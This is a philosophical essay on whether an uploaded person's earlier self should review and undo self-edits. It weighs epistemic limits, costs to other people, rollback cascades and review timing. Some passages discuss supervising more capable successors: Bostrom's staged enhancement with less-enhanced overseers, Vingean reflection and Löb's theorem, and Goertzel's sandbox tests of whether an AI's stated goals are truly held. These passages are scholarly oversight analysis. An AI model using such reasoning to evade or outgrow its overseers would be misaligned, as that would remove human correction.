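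Bykvist (2015), in *Transformative Experience*, reports Paul's answer that such a choice can be rational only if the person values discovering what the new life is like, whether or not that life turns out to be good. This doesn't help Bailey's judge much, because if the judge approves, the gatekeeper overwrites it with the altered self, who has already made the discovery.

Goertzel (2026) remarks in *Goals That Grow Back* that the version of a person who makes a choice like this isn't around afterwards to say whether it was right. Old-version review would bring that version back. The earlier version would still lack the experience, but it would know how the change had turned out for this particular person. Someone deciding whether to become a vampire, in Paul's example, can't know that.

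That is an advantage, because statistics about other people may not apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by the philosopher Sarah Moss, in which half of the people who experience childbirth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might be in the second group doesn't know that her own chance is 50 per cent. Bailey's judge needn't worry about which group it belongs to, because the altered self shared its history and temperament until the change. The judge only has to decide whether to believe what the altered self tells it.

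Several philosophers think Paul overstates how hard it is to know what an experience is like before having it. Harman argues that caring for a much younger sibling provides some evidence about parenthood. Kind thinks we can imagine an unfamiliar experience more or less well, and that someone with a good enough imagination could extrapolate from babysitting to having a child. Arpaly thinks we imagine poorly because we overlook details. Most people, for instance, have never considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach. If Arpaly is right, the altered self could help its earlier self judge considerably better by listing the details it has overlooked.

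Paul replies to Harman that someone with enough similar experience may already have known what being a parent is like, in which case having a child wouldn't transform them. This protects her claim by making it depend on the person. If an upload slightly improves its memory, its earlier self has had good and bad days for remembering things and can extrapolate from them. If the upload adds a sense of magnetic fields, its earlier self has nothing to extrapolate from. The objection to using an earlier self as judge is therefore much stronger for some edits than for others.

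*Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) argues that many transformative experiences also build up over long periods. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of love, which starts with a smile and a coffee and may lead, decades later, to a life neither person could have imagined. A rolling judge would easily follow each step of such a change, because it has lived all but the last day of the altered self's life. The original self, however, might not understand any of the change.

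### When the altered self has lost the old view

The altered self may be no better at understanding the earlier one. Adults marvel that they ever believed in Santa Claus, and the Stanford Encyclopedia uses this as an example of how people lose the ability to take up a perspective too different from their own. So the altered self could remember all the earlier self's opinions and still be bad at explaining why anybody would hold them.

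What people want is often a bad guide to what is good for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Some philosophers try to avoid such partial views by imagining a better-informed judge. On a full-information account of well-being, what is good for the woman is what she would want if she were fully informed, including about what her possible lives would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable.

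*Against utilitarianism*, an essay on LessWrong, reconstructs Sobel's argument by going through the possible evaluators. Each resembles somebody in old-version review:

- An evaluator who hasn't lived a life must rely on descriptions of it, and the experience may contain information that no description can provide. Bailey's judge is in this position when it interviews the altered self.
- A "serial" evaluator lives one life after another and remembers them. But somebody who has spent years at a royal court can't then live as a villager who has never left the village, because the memories change what village life is like. The altered self is a serial evaluator who has lived two lives.
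- An "amnesia" evaluator forgets each life before starting the next, and so comes to each one fresh. Its judgements may then differ from one period to another, and something has to settle the disagreement. A judge who tried out the new mind, went back and later received the memories would be in much the same position.

Sobel's objection goes beyond the difficulty of arranging such evaluators. In a passage quoted by Murphy (1999), he says that the limitations an ideal judge lacks "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. Rosati (1995) likewise asks whether we can evaluate our options from outside the lives they offer.

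The LessWrong essay answers that Sobel's argument requires an evaluator who never makes a mistake, and that all three become usable without that requirement. It cites Stephen Campbell's suggestion that a ranking of lives can be accurate without being perfectly precise, as when we compare flavours of ice cream. I find this more convincing for old-version review than for the theory Sobel was attacking. An evaluator's mistakes are a serious problem for a theory that defines a good life as whatever the evaluator would choose, but a safeguard only has to prevent more harm than it causes.

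A commenter on the essay suggested that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable. Bailey's gatekeeper couldn't act on that answer, because it has to overwrite one of the two minds. The rules would have to specify in advance which mind survives if the judge can't tell which is better.

### Breakdowns and new outlooks

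How much shared experience a judge needs depends on what it is looking for. Another commenter imagined two people who each live for one day, Alice reading a good book and Bob being beaten up by angry baboons. Anyone can see whose day was better. The reply was that one easy comparison doesn't make every comparison possible, just as being able to tell that one simple computer program will halt doesn't mean we can tell whether any given program will.

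Both are right, and Bailey's examples include easy and hard cases. To detect a psychotic breakdown, the judge can check whether the altered self knows where it is, recognises its friends, can follow an argument and can still do its job. The earlier self can spot lost abilities better than a doctor can, because it can try the same tasks and compare the results. If it can read a page of Russian and the altered self can't, it can tell that the altered self has lost an ability without knowing what the loss feels like.

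Experience sometimes helps in judging even a breakdown. One of Arpaly's examples is a depressed person whose family don't believe them because the relatives overestimate how well they can imagine depression. A judge who has never been depressed could make the same mistake about an altered self that works efficiently but feels terrible.

A new outlook is much harder to assess. Suppose Finney's rigid man believes any evening not spent working is wasted, and a drastic change lets him enjoy other people's company. He spends his first day talking to strangers and finishes nothing. The judge still has the rigidity that made the change worthwhile, so he sees a loss of discipline and rejects the changed man. Bailey's worry that the original self would cap his growth is the same problem over a lifetime.

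It would be better to let the judge reject a mind for any reason it can state and check from the outside than to let it reject a mind only for a breakdown. "He has killed someone" would qualify as a reason, but "he seems weird" would not. Allowing rejection only for a breakdown would free Finney's rigid man, but it would also let through Clark's man, who is healthy and delighted with himself, and Gandhi's murderous successor, who may be competent. The judge can object to these two without having lived as either, because it only needs to find out that one has abandoned his goal and the other kills people.

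### Interviews, records and trial runs

Badger (1998) thought that if the two selves could talk to each other, it should be fairly clear by the time of judgement whether the new one was acceptable. Conversation is a good way to find out whether a mind can still reason, but it is less useful for conveying what a new life is like, even when the altered self is honest. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, discusses the idea that something is good for me if my fully informed self would want me to want it. He argues that what the informed self could reasonably want me to want is limited by what it could reliably convey to me. An altered self might therefore be right about its new life but unable to give the judge a good reason to believe it, in which case the judge could reasonably reject the new self and be wrong.

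The judge could also inspect a record of the altered self's messages, payments and decisions. The altered self would have less chance to charm the judge this way than in an interview. But if it gave away half its savings, the record would only show how much it gave and to whom, and the judge would still have to work out whether this was generosity or mania.

A third possibility is a trial followed by an automatic return. The person agrees beforehand that the gatekeeper will undo the change after a fixed time, whatever either self thinks. The restored self, perhaps given some memories of the trial, studies recordings of it and decides whether to make the change again. The altered self can't avoid the return by performing well at the end, but it can still try to leave a good impression.

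The memories are the difficult part because, as Bailey warned, they would carry the new mind's perspective. Suppose the new mind loved durian. A memory of the smell would have to include the pleasure, since that is what the earlier self most needs to know about, but it might then leave the earlier self craving durian and no longer quite the old mind.

It would help to ask the altered self which life it prefers before the return, and to ask the restored self the same question after it has studied the trial. If both prefer the new life, that is good evidence for it, because each would be expected to favour its own. If both prefer the old one, the change was probably a mistake. If each prefers its own life, repeating the trial is unlikely to help, because they may give the same answers every time. Some changes also take longer than a day for either self to judge, as Hanson objected.

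### What stated goals reveal

The simplest way for the judge to find out what the altered self is trying to achieve is to ask, but Goertzel's essay, which is mainly about AI systems, explains why the answer may be of little use. A goal is *stored* if the mind contains a sentence expressing it. It is *stable* if the mind's deliberate changes to itself are constrained so that they don't drift away from it. It is *possessed* if the mind's own processes would rebuild it after somebody deleted it.

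A person's honesty, for example, consists of habits and memories rather than a sentence in their head. Honest people notice deceptions, find evasion an effort and remember how lies have hurt them. Deleting the words "be honest" would leave all of that in place, and the goal would probably return. An edit could also remove the habits and memories but leave the words. The altered self would then recite the earlier self's principles perfectly in an interview, but nothing would make it follow them afterwards.

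To tell the difference, Goertzel proposes copying the mind into a sandbox, an isolated environment, and damaging the copy. The experimenter deletes the stated goal, erases some of the memories that support it or cuts its links to action, then measures how long the goal takes to regain control of behaviour. Goertzel has worked out the theory and says the experiments will follow soon. With an upload, however, the copy would be a person, and damaging a person for an experiment would be hard to justify.

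A reader of the essay objected that the test measures how far a mind has moved from its current goals, but doesn't distinguish damage from a good reason to change them. A cult member's faith, for example, might recover faster than anything else in his mind. Goertzel decided at 18 that he would never have children, because they would distract him from research, and he now has five. If he had held that goal more firmly, it might have recovered each time he began to change his mind. Goertzel (2024) had already argued for combining the pursuit of stable goals with moderate change in them, depending on the situation. The sandbox test could show the judge what the altered self really cares about, but the judge would still have to decide whether the situation called for a change in goals.

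### The reversal test

A judge may also reject an altered self just because the judge is used to its own way of life. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check on this bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If people think that both increasing and decreasing some quantity would be bad, they need to explain why the present level can't be improved on. If they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias, a preference for the way things are just because they are that way.

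Suppose the altered self trusts people 10 per cent more than the judge does, and the judge disapproves. The gatekeeper asks whether the judge would prefer to be 10 per cent less trusting, and the judge finds that idea horrible too. It is very unlikely that the judge happened to start at the ideal level of trust, so it needs a better reason to stay there than having always been that way. It may have one if, for example, it lends money for a living and has learned which level works from years of bad loans and missed opportunities.

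Bostrom and Ord added a second version, the double reversal test, for people who think they have such a reason. The judge imagines that an illness is about to make it 10 per cent less trusting, and that doctors can offset the loss with a permanent treatment. It would presumably accept. Years later the illness clears up, and the treatment leaves the judge more trusting than it has ever been. If it would not then ask the doctors to reduce its trust again, it should wonder why it rejected an altered self with exactly that level of trust.

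The test is most useful for traits that come in degrees, because it is hard to say what the opposite of acquiring a magnetic sense or a new religion would be. The altered self should take the test too, because the new mind is now its status quo. Failing the test suggests that a judge is biased, but a biased judge may still be right to reject the altered self.

### Judging a cleverer mind

The judge is at a further disadvantage if the change has made the altered self more intelligent. During the Extropians' debate on the singularity, two months before Bailey's proposal, Finney (1998) argued that we could be like ants compared with the minds to come and still predict some of their behaviour, as ants can predict some of ours. A less intelligent judge could at least check whether the altered self had kept its promises and whether anyone had got hurt.

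One way to help the earlier self judge is to keep each change small. In chapter 12 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes an institution of emulations, his term for uploads, that become more intelligent in stages. A few copies take an enhancement first, and copies without it test them for unwanted changes in motivation. The enhancement spreads only if the results are good. The less enhanced copies supervise the more enhanced ones, so authority stays with the minds closest to the original.

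If each stage increases ability by 10 per cent, the most advanced copies are more than ten times as capable as the original after 25 stages, and no supervisor has had to examine a mind more than 10 per cent above its own level. But the checks have to work every time. If each stage has an independent 2 per cent chance of letting a corrupted motive through, the chance that at least one gets through in 25 stages is about 40 per cent. Small steps also bring back the problem of drift, although Bostrom's institution can keep many unenhanced copies running to watch for it.

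Trusting a more intelligent successor is difficult even in theory. An earlier self that could predict exactly what its successor would do would have to be as intelligent as the successor. It must therefore trust the way its successor chooses actions without knowing what those actions will be. Researchers call this problem Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) examines it for agents that rely on mathematical proof.

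Suppose the earlier self and its successor both reason in a formal system *T*, and the successor acts only after proving in *T* that the action is safe. Let φ be the statement that a particular action is safe, and let □φ mean that *T* can prove φ. To trust the successor, the earlier self needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true, which means proving

□φ → φ

for every action that the successor might take. But Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* also proves φ. So the earlier self can vouch for the successor's proof only if *T* already proves that the action is safe, and it can't give general approval to actions it hasn't examined. It could vouch for a successor that used a weaker system, but then each generation would have to reason in a weaker system than the last.

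People don't usually trust one another on the basis of formal proofs, and uploads presumably wouldn't either. Bailey's judge also has the advantage of meeting the altered self after it has acted. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can expect the grandmaster to win, and can check the result afterwards. The judge would find it much harder to check whether a cleverer self was right to turn down a good job or end an old friendship, because it may not be able to follow the reasons and the results may take years to appear.

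## Why rejecting a change costs more the longer the altered self has acted

Even a judge who understands the altered self perfectly has to decide whether getting rid of it is worth the trouble. Set out step by step, Hanson's objection to waiting runs roughly as follows:

1. A person needs more than a day to find out whether they like a new version of themselves.
2. Meanwhile, the new version deals with other people.
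3. Those people won't want to backtrack on their dealings with it.
4. So rejecting the new version gets more expensive the longer the review waits.
5. So nobody can afford to use old-version review very often.

Many changes, but not all, take more than a day to judge. A psychotic breakdown may be obvious by the evening, but it could take a year to discover that a new taste for risk is ruining a career. An altered self with a job and friends will deal with other people in the meantime. An upload that spent a month alone in a library could go back without affecting anyone else, though it would lose what it had read.

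Hanson's third premise is too general, because some people would be glad to backtrack. If the altered self sold its house at half price, the buyer would want the sale to stand, but the family would want to cancel it. Restoring the seller's earlier mind wouldn't get the house back for them. The buyer would have to agree to return it, or a court would have to make him. Reversion is therefore likely to annoy the people who gained from the altered self's actions without helping the people who lost.

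A review that ends in approval undoes nothing, so a person could hold reviews every day if few of them ended in rejection. The conclusion that one "can't afford to invoke it very often" fails to separate the review from the rejection. However, even an approval causes problems if other people know the review is coming. Hanson asked how often clients would tolerate a person forgetting their dealings, but a careful client would start to worry before it had happened once. A client who signs a contract on Tuesday can't be sure that the person will remember signing it on Wednesday, so the client may wait or ask for better terms.

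### What Anna loses

Suppose an upload called Anna, who runs a small design business, edits herself to be bolder. After thirty days, her earlier self wakes up, dislikes what it sees and rejects the change. This has several kinds of costs, and they don't all grow at the same rate.

She loses whatever she learned, such as how to use new software or why her biggest client was unhappy. This loss grows with the time she experiences, so it is greatest for a fast upload.

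The number of promises that a reversion puts at risk, by contrast, levels off. If Anna makes two promises a day and takes ten days to keep each one, she has about twenty outstanding from day 10 onward, so a reversion on day 30 puts no more at risk than one on day 10. The restored Anna could keep some of them if somebody gave her a list, but bold Anna may have agreed to things the restored Anna would never do, such as speaking at a conference.

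Damage to relationships probably keeps growing. Anna's old friends remember things they did with her that month, which she no longer remembers, and the friends she made during the month have never met the person who comes back. If she quarrelled with a colleague, he is still angry and she doesn't know why. She can apologise, but it would mean little when she can't remember what she did.

Finally, restoration cannot undo some of the altered self's acts. Anna may have told somebody's secret, knocked down a wall or given her savings away. These acts stay done whether or not she goes back, so they are drawbacks of having made the change, not of reversing it. They matter to the decision only if the altered self is better placed than the restored one to deal with the results. The altered self knows, for example, why she knocked down the wall and what she meant to build there. A judge who counted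 all the month's damage as a reason against going back would be more likely to keep an altered self the more harm it had done.

### Bailey's replies

Bailey called the cost "a small price to pay" for making sure that his mind didn't take a completely undesirable path. He argued that any cost becomes palatable when the aim is survival, and gave health care as his example. People do spend enormous sums to stay alive, but Bailey's judge may reject a mind merely for being weird, which is more like having major surgery for a cold. The comparison with medicine also overlooks the effect on other people. Anna's clients and friends lose something too when she reverts, though their own survival isn't at stake.

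Bailey also argued that the loss from rejecting a change grows with time only if a person treats time as a commodity. Someone who has no deadline and wants a better mind isn't hurt much by losing a week. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about lost learning, particularly for an upload that expects to live for a thousand years. It doesn't answer Hanson's point about other people, because Anna's clients have deadlines even if she doesn't.

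Bailey suggested "rogue identity insurance" for bad business deals. If a cancelled deal costs a client 2,000 dollars and Anna has twenty deals open when the judge rejects her, the insurer pays out 40,000 dollars. If one review in fifty ends in rejection, the average payout is 800 dollars per review, and a sensible insurer would charge more than that to somebody who edited herself recklessly. Like other insurance, it might also make people careless, since Anna's judge could reject her more readily if someone else was paying. The main limitation is that the insurer can only pay for losses that have a price, which excludes most damage to friendships and any crimes the altered self committed.

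Bailey's remaining remedy was to transfer selected memories, so that Anna would know whom she had met and what she had promised. He thought this should be possible without changing the old mind.

His own warning about the new mind's perspective suggests otherwise. A memory preserves what a person noticed and how they interpreted it, and leaves out most of what happened. For example, an edit might make someone suspicious. At lunch, a colleague glances at the door twice. The earlier self would have missed this or assumed that he was expecting someone. The altered self notices, decides that he is hiding something, and feels cold towards him. If the gatekeeper copies that memory, the restored self will remember lunch with a shifty colleague and have no other memory of the lunch to compare it with. After thirty such lunches, it will have plenty of what seems to be its own evidence that its colleagues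 can't be trusted, and could reason its way back to the suspicion that the judge rejected.

A more factual record would avoid much of this. A list of names, payments and promises doesn't include anyone's feelings, and the restored self could watch a video of the lunch, see the colleague looking at the door, and decide why. But thirty days of recordings, at sixteen waking hours a day, would last 480 hours. Watching a tenth of them would take 48 hours, and Anna would still feel like a stranger to the people in them.

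### Two friends and two verdicts

Hanson's most awkward case involves two friends, Anna and Beth, who both edit themselves. Over a month, they change together in a way they both like. Anna's earlier self then disapproves of the new Anna, while Beth's earlier self approves of the new Beth. Hanson asked whether Anna should revert.

Bailey replied that both old minds would evaluate both new minds. Since the two were friends beforehand, each would probably approve only of minds that were "platonically compatible". He conceded that the arrangement added something to the prospect of growing apart.

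His answer works if the verdicts agree. If both judges approve, the altered friends stay together, and if both reject, the original friends resume their friendship, both missing the same month. But if the verdicts differ, the earlier Anna has to get on with the altered Beth, even though those two have never been friends.

For example, suppose the two friends' outlooks are points on a line, and their friendship survives a difference of up to 3 units. Anna starts at 0 and Beth at 2. Both move 3 units in the same direction, to 3 and 5, so they are still 2 apart. Anna's judge tolerates a change of up to 2 units and rejects her, while Beth's judge tolerates up to 4 and lets her stay. Anna goes back to 0 and Beth remains at 5. They are now 5 apart, so the friendship ends. It would have survived if both had stayed or both had gone back.

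The judges could anticipate this. Beth's judge could reject the altered Beth if she seemed likely to get on badly with the original Anna. But then Beth would lose a change that her own earlier self liked, because of a verdict on somebody else.

Split verdicts needn't be rare, either. If each judge independently rejects one change in ten, both accept 81 per cent of the time, both reject 1 per cent of the time, and they disagree 18 per cent of the time. So in about 95 per cent of the cases where anyone goes back, only one of the two does. Friends who changed together would presumably get the same verdict more often, which supports Bailey. But people have more than one friend, and in a circle of ten with the same independent odds, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one goes back.

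Beth might decide to revert anyway, to keep Anna company. Her other friends would then face the same question about her.

### The domino effect

Computer scientists have studied this chain reaction in processes, which are running programs that work together by sending one another messages. Each process saves its state from time to time as a checkpoint, from which it can restart after a failure. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, recall how a 1975 paper by Randell introduced the "domino effect", the danger that a single error will make several interacting processes lose all their ability to recover because they didn't coordinate their recovery arrangements.

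The 1975 paper suits the comparison with minds better than most work on crashes would. The later reprint, *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978), addresses mistakes left in the design of software as well as occasional hardware faults. A mind that has installed a bad outlook is doing what its new design makes it do, rather than crashing.

Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002), in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, explain the rule behind the domino effect. A system is in a consistent state if, whenever one process has received a message, the sender's state shows that it sent the message. The state is still consistent if a sent message hasn't arrived, since it may be in transit, but no process can receive a message that was never sent. So if a sender goes back to before it sent a message, the receiver must go back to before it received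 the message.

Anna and Beth can show how far this goes. They are planning a shop, and they store copies of themselves on different days.

| Day | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | stores copy A0 | stores copy B0 |
| 1 | hears the idea | suggests opening a shop |
| 2 | stores copy A2 | |
| 3 | offers to pay half | hears the offer |
| 4 | | stores copy B4 |
| 5 | hears about the lease | tells Anna she has signed a lease |
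| 6 | stores copy A6 | |
| 7 | promises to work on Saturdays | hears the promise |
| 8 | fails her review | |

If the gatekeepers insisted on consistency, Anna's reversion would go like this:

1. Anna goes back to A6, who has not promised to work on Saturdays. Beth remembers the promise, so she has to go back to B4.
2. B4 has not told anyone about a lease. A6 remembers hearing about it, so Anna has to go back to A2.
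3. A2 has not offered to pay half. B4 remembers the offer, so Beth has to go back to B0.
4. B0 has not suggested a shop. A2 remembers the suggestion, so Anna has to go back to A0.

Anna's judge objected to two days of her life, but she and Beth have each lost eight days. Only the first pair of stored copies turned out to be useful.

Anna and Beth could have stopped the reversion at day 6 by both storing copies that day, when neither had a message on its way to the other. Elnozahy and colleagues call this coordinated checkpointing. Randell's 1975 paper proposed its own recovery strategy for interacting processes, which he called "conversations". Even with copies from day 6, Beth would lose two days because of a verdict on Anna, and she has presumably talked to other people in that time. If Anna and everyone who hears from her, directly or indirectly, each talk to two new people a day, 2,187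 people are involved after a week and nearly 4.8 million after a fortnight. Real circles of friends overlap, so the true numbers would be lower, but nobody is going to revert so many people because Anna became too bold.

People don't need to be consistent in this sense. If nobody makes Beth go back, she remembers a promise that Anna doesn't, and she can tell Anna about it. People cope with one another's forgetfulness all the time, whereas a program may have no way to deal with a message that was apparently never sent. The domino effect comes from making everybody's memories agree. Hanson's friends and clients would more likely refuse to go back, and put up with someone who has forgotten them.

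The computer scientists' distinction between sending and receiving is still useful. If Beth had lost her memory of day 7 and Anna had kept hers, Anna could have made the promise again. But Anna is the one who lost her memory, so she has to take Beth's word for what she promised, and Beth could exaggerate. A reversion is therefore harder on other people when the altered self has made promises than when it has mostly listened.

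The comparison is also weaker because the survey covers only processes that stop after a failure, not those that misbehave. An altered self keeps talking throughout the review interval, and Beth may have picked up some of its worst ideas. If Anna reverted, Beth would still have those ideas, even if their memories matched perfectly.

### Printers, cash machines and cancelled leases

Some things a computer system deals with can't return to an earlier state. Elnozahy and colleagues give the examples of a printer, which can't unprint a character, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has given a customer. They call such things the outside world. Before a system sends output there, it must ensure it can recover the state from which it sends that output, whatever fails afterwards. This is called the output-commit problem.

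Most of the people Anna deals with belong to the outside world in this sense. Her landlord has no stored copy of himself from before she signed the lease, and he wouldn't want to use one if he had it. The remedy for computers doesn't work here. A computer system that has paid out money needs to return to the state in which it paid, so saving that state first is enough, but Anna's judge wants to get rid of the state in which she signed the lease. Only the judge's approval can give the landlord an equivalent guarantee, so the altered Anna can't sign until after her review.

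The survey measures the burden of such guarantees partly by how long they delay each output. If Anna makes decisions at random times and her judge wakes every 24 hours, each decision waits twelve hours on average. If the judge wakes every thirty days, the average wait is fifteen days, and her clients will have gone elsewhere.

Elnozahy and colleagues also describe how a system can recover work done since the last checkpoint by logging every unpredictable event, such as the arrival of a message, and replaying the log to the restored process in the original order. The process behaves predictably between those events, so it returns to the state it was in before the failure. The gatekeeper could similarly replay to Anna everything people said to her, leaving out what the altered self thought of it. That would avoid the suspicious memories of lunch. But the earlier Anna wouldn't give the same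 replies. Bold Anna told a client that his logo was ugly, and everything he said for the next hour was a response to that. The earlier Anna would have praised the logo, so the rest of the conversation wouldn't make sense when replayed to her.

Databases have an alternative to waiting. A long transaction ties up parts of a database and keeps shorter transactions waiting. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting it into a series of smaller transactions, with other people's transactions allowed in between. The database system guarantees that it will either complete the whole series or run "compensating transactions" to amend the part already done. Similarly, someone who has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a hire car might cancel the hotel and the flight.

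An altered self could act in this way too. Anna signs the lease without waiting for her review. If the judge rejects her, the restored Anna ends the lease, pays the penalty and apologises. This doesn't put the world back as it was, because the landlord has already turned away another tenant, but it may leave him no worse off. It works only if she has a record of what the altered Anna did and can make up for each act. Nothing makes up for telling a secret, for example. The longer the altered Anna has held the lease, the more there usually is to make up for, since she may have hired staff and installed shelves.

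So the altered self can either make everybody wait for every decision, or act at once and handle the consequences of any rejection. By the insurer's figures, one review in fifty ends in rejection and a cancelled deal costs 2,000 dollars, so acting at once costs an average of 40 dollars per open deal. If a client would lose more than that by waiting, letting the altered self act is cheaper. This calculation covers only deals that the restored self can make up for with money.

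### Collingridge's dilemma

Hanson's argument has the same structure as a well-known problem in the politics of technology, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argues that when a technology is new, people could control it but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow". Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) includes his shorter version: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

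*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Later generations could see the harm but found it very hard to change anything. Collingridge blamed the growing interdependence of technologies, since changing one means changing many others.

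*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, adds that people who have arranged their lives around a technology gain an interest in keeping it, and describes them as constituencies that obstruct control. Hanson wrote mainly about people who would find a reversion inconvenient, but some of them would have good reason to fight it. An employer who hired the bold Anna doesn't want the timid one. Somebody who has fallen in love with the altered self would lose that person altogether. Both may well plead with the judge, and they know things about the altered self that the judge doesn't.

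Old-version review has one large advantage over the control of cars, because the gatekeeper has kept an exact copy of Anna, while nobody kept a copy of the cities of 1908. Restoring that copy is as easy after ten years as after ten minutes, and only her surroundings have become harder to change.

Collingridge recommended making decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Croy objected that this flexibility costs money, and that people who can't predict what will go wrong can't tell how much of it to buy, since the mistakes might turn out to be trivial or rare. The same objection applies to Bailey, who couldn't know that review was a small burden compared with the risk without some idea of how often self-editing goes wrong and how much harm it does.

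Croy didn't think people ever have to choose between knowing nothing and knowing too late. He pointed out that the consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to predict than those of the car in 1908, because by then people had so much experience with cars. The first upload to try an edit would be like a motorist in 1908, but the thousandth could find out what had happened to the previous 999. Its judge would know what to look for and might not have to wait as long, so Hanson's first premise is weaker for edits that many people have already tried.

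### Does the cost have to rise?

Software engineers have believed for decades that a mistake becomes more expensive to correct the longer it lasts. A much-copied chart from 1981 showed the cost of fixing an error in a large project rising about a hundredfold before the software reached its users. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced most citations of the idea to the book containing that chart or to related work, then tested the idea on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014.

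The developers had recorded when each error entered the project, when somebody removed it, and how long they spent finding and fixing errors. Contrary to the traditional view, errors that survived into later stages mostly did not take far more work. Errors from before development began took a median of 10 minutes to fix during design inspections and 11 minutes during system tests, near the end. For coding errors, the median rose from 10 minutes in the programmer's own review to 16 in the final tests with users, a difference that was not statistically significant. The largest significant rise was for planning errors, from 8 minutes to 24, which is threefold rather than a hundredfold.

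Menzies and colleagues argue only that nobody should assume delay always matters. They suggest that the effect may be a relic of the punched-card era, may come and go, or may occur only in very large systems. Modern methods and tools may also have made it easier to change old work. The projects they studied were mostly small, typically taking a team of six or seven about two months. All used a development method designed to catch errors early, and two of the study's four authors worked for the institute that promoted the method.

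If the result carries over to minds at all, it suggests that Hanson was using time as a stand-in for how much people have built on a mistake and how hard that is to change. These two things determine how hard the mistake is to correct. Anna's reversion might be about equally disruptive on any day of a quiet fortnight, then become much more disruptive on the afternoon she signs the lease.

However, the study's data stop before the software reaches its users, so they mostly leave out effects on people outside the project. Anna has customers from the first day. At workshops that Menzies and colleagues cite, engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported that errors in large projects cost more than a hundred times as much to fix after delivery as early on, though nobody can now check the figures. The study offers no evidence against Hanson's worry, which was about clients and friends.

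Unlike Anna's judge, the programmers corrected each error and kept the work they had done since. If they had instead gone back to the version from before the error each time, they would have lost more work with every day of delay, however good their tools were. Rejecting a change under old-version review does the same to a mind, so the loss must grow for as long as the altered self keeps learning anything worth keeping. Repairing a mind might also be harder after a month than after a day, since a new attitude could spread into many other beliefs. But if Anna's boldness stayed fairly separate from the rest of her, toning it down might take about as much work on day 30 as on day 1, whereas by going back she would lose thirty times as many days.

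## When to hold the review, and how to keep a bad change cheap to undo

Anna's earlier self could avoid most of these losses by examining the bold Anna on her first evening, as Bailey wanted, but it would have very few of her decisions to examine. Waiting would give it more, and there is a simple rule for estimating how much evidence a clean record provides.

Call a decision faulty if the earlier self would condemn it on inspection, and let *p* be the share of the altered self's decisions that are faulty. The chance of seeing no fault in *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95 per cent confidence, the judge can rule out any *p* that would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely, so the borderline value satisfies

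(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

If Anna makes 50 decisions a day, a first day with no bad decisions rules out only error rates above about 6 per cent. She could average three bad decisions a day and still have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of reaching her first review without one. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, the judge needs 60 days of decisions, 3,000 in all, with no bad ones, and even then Anna might be making a bad decision every three weeks.

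The rule also overstates what the judge can detect, in two ways. First, it holds only if the decisions are independent samples of everything the altered self might do, but some faults appear only in particular circumstances. If Anna's new boldness makes her reckless only when somebody offers her a loan, 3,000 decisions about typefaces will not reveal it. Second, the rule applies only to faults that the earlier self never commits. If the old Anna got 1 decision in 100 wrong, a conventional statistical test needs about 2,300 decisions from each Anna to have a good chance of detecting that the new one gets 2 in 100 wrong.

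A fast upload could finish its own thinking sooner. At 36,500 times human speed, it would experience 60 days in less than two and a half minutes. But a decision about a client often depends on what the client said about the previous decision, and the client would still take days to reply.

### Asking a mind that may be undone whether it is happy

The judge could save time by asking the altered self how it likes its new life. Experiments on ordinary choices suggest that the answer may depend on whether the altered self thinks it can still go back.

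For *Decisions and Revisions* (2002), Gilbert and Ebert taught a short photography course to 64 Harvard students. Each student printed two photographs that meant something to them, rated how much they preferred one to the other, and had to give one away. Some students could swap the prints during the next few days, while the others had to make a final choice. Part of each group predicted how they would feel about their prints, and the rest reported how they felt.

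The predictors expected that being able to swap would make no difference. But among the 25 students whose actual feelings the researchers analysed, those with a final choice grew fonder of the print they had kept than those who could still change their minds (*p* = 0.03). The gap remained about a week later, after the chance to swap had expired, although the evidence for it was slightly weaker (*p* = 0.06).

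The students with a final choice may simply have chosen more carefully, so Gilbert and Ebert had 60 other students choose between two art posters and told them only afterwards whether they could exchange their poster. Fifteen minutes later, only the students who could not exchange their poster ranked it higher than before. Yet when 89 people read descriptions of both versions of the experiment, 66 per cent wanted to be in the one that allowed exchanges.

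Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people first try to change what they dislike, and start making the best of it only when they can't. Six years later, Gilbert told Edge that he had acted on the finding by proposing to the woman he lived with, and that he loved her more as his wife than he had as his girlfriend.

Like a student who can still swap, an altered self awaiting review may keep looking for flaws in its new life. It may then give the judge a less favourable report than it would if the change were permanent, and an early verdict that relied on this report would be biased towards rejection. A judge who returned every few weeks indefinitely, like Bailey's t0, might never let the altered self settle.

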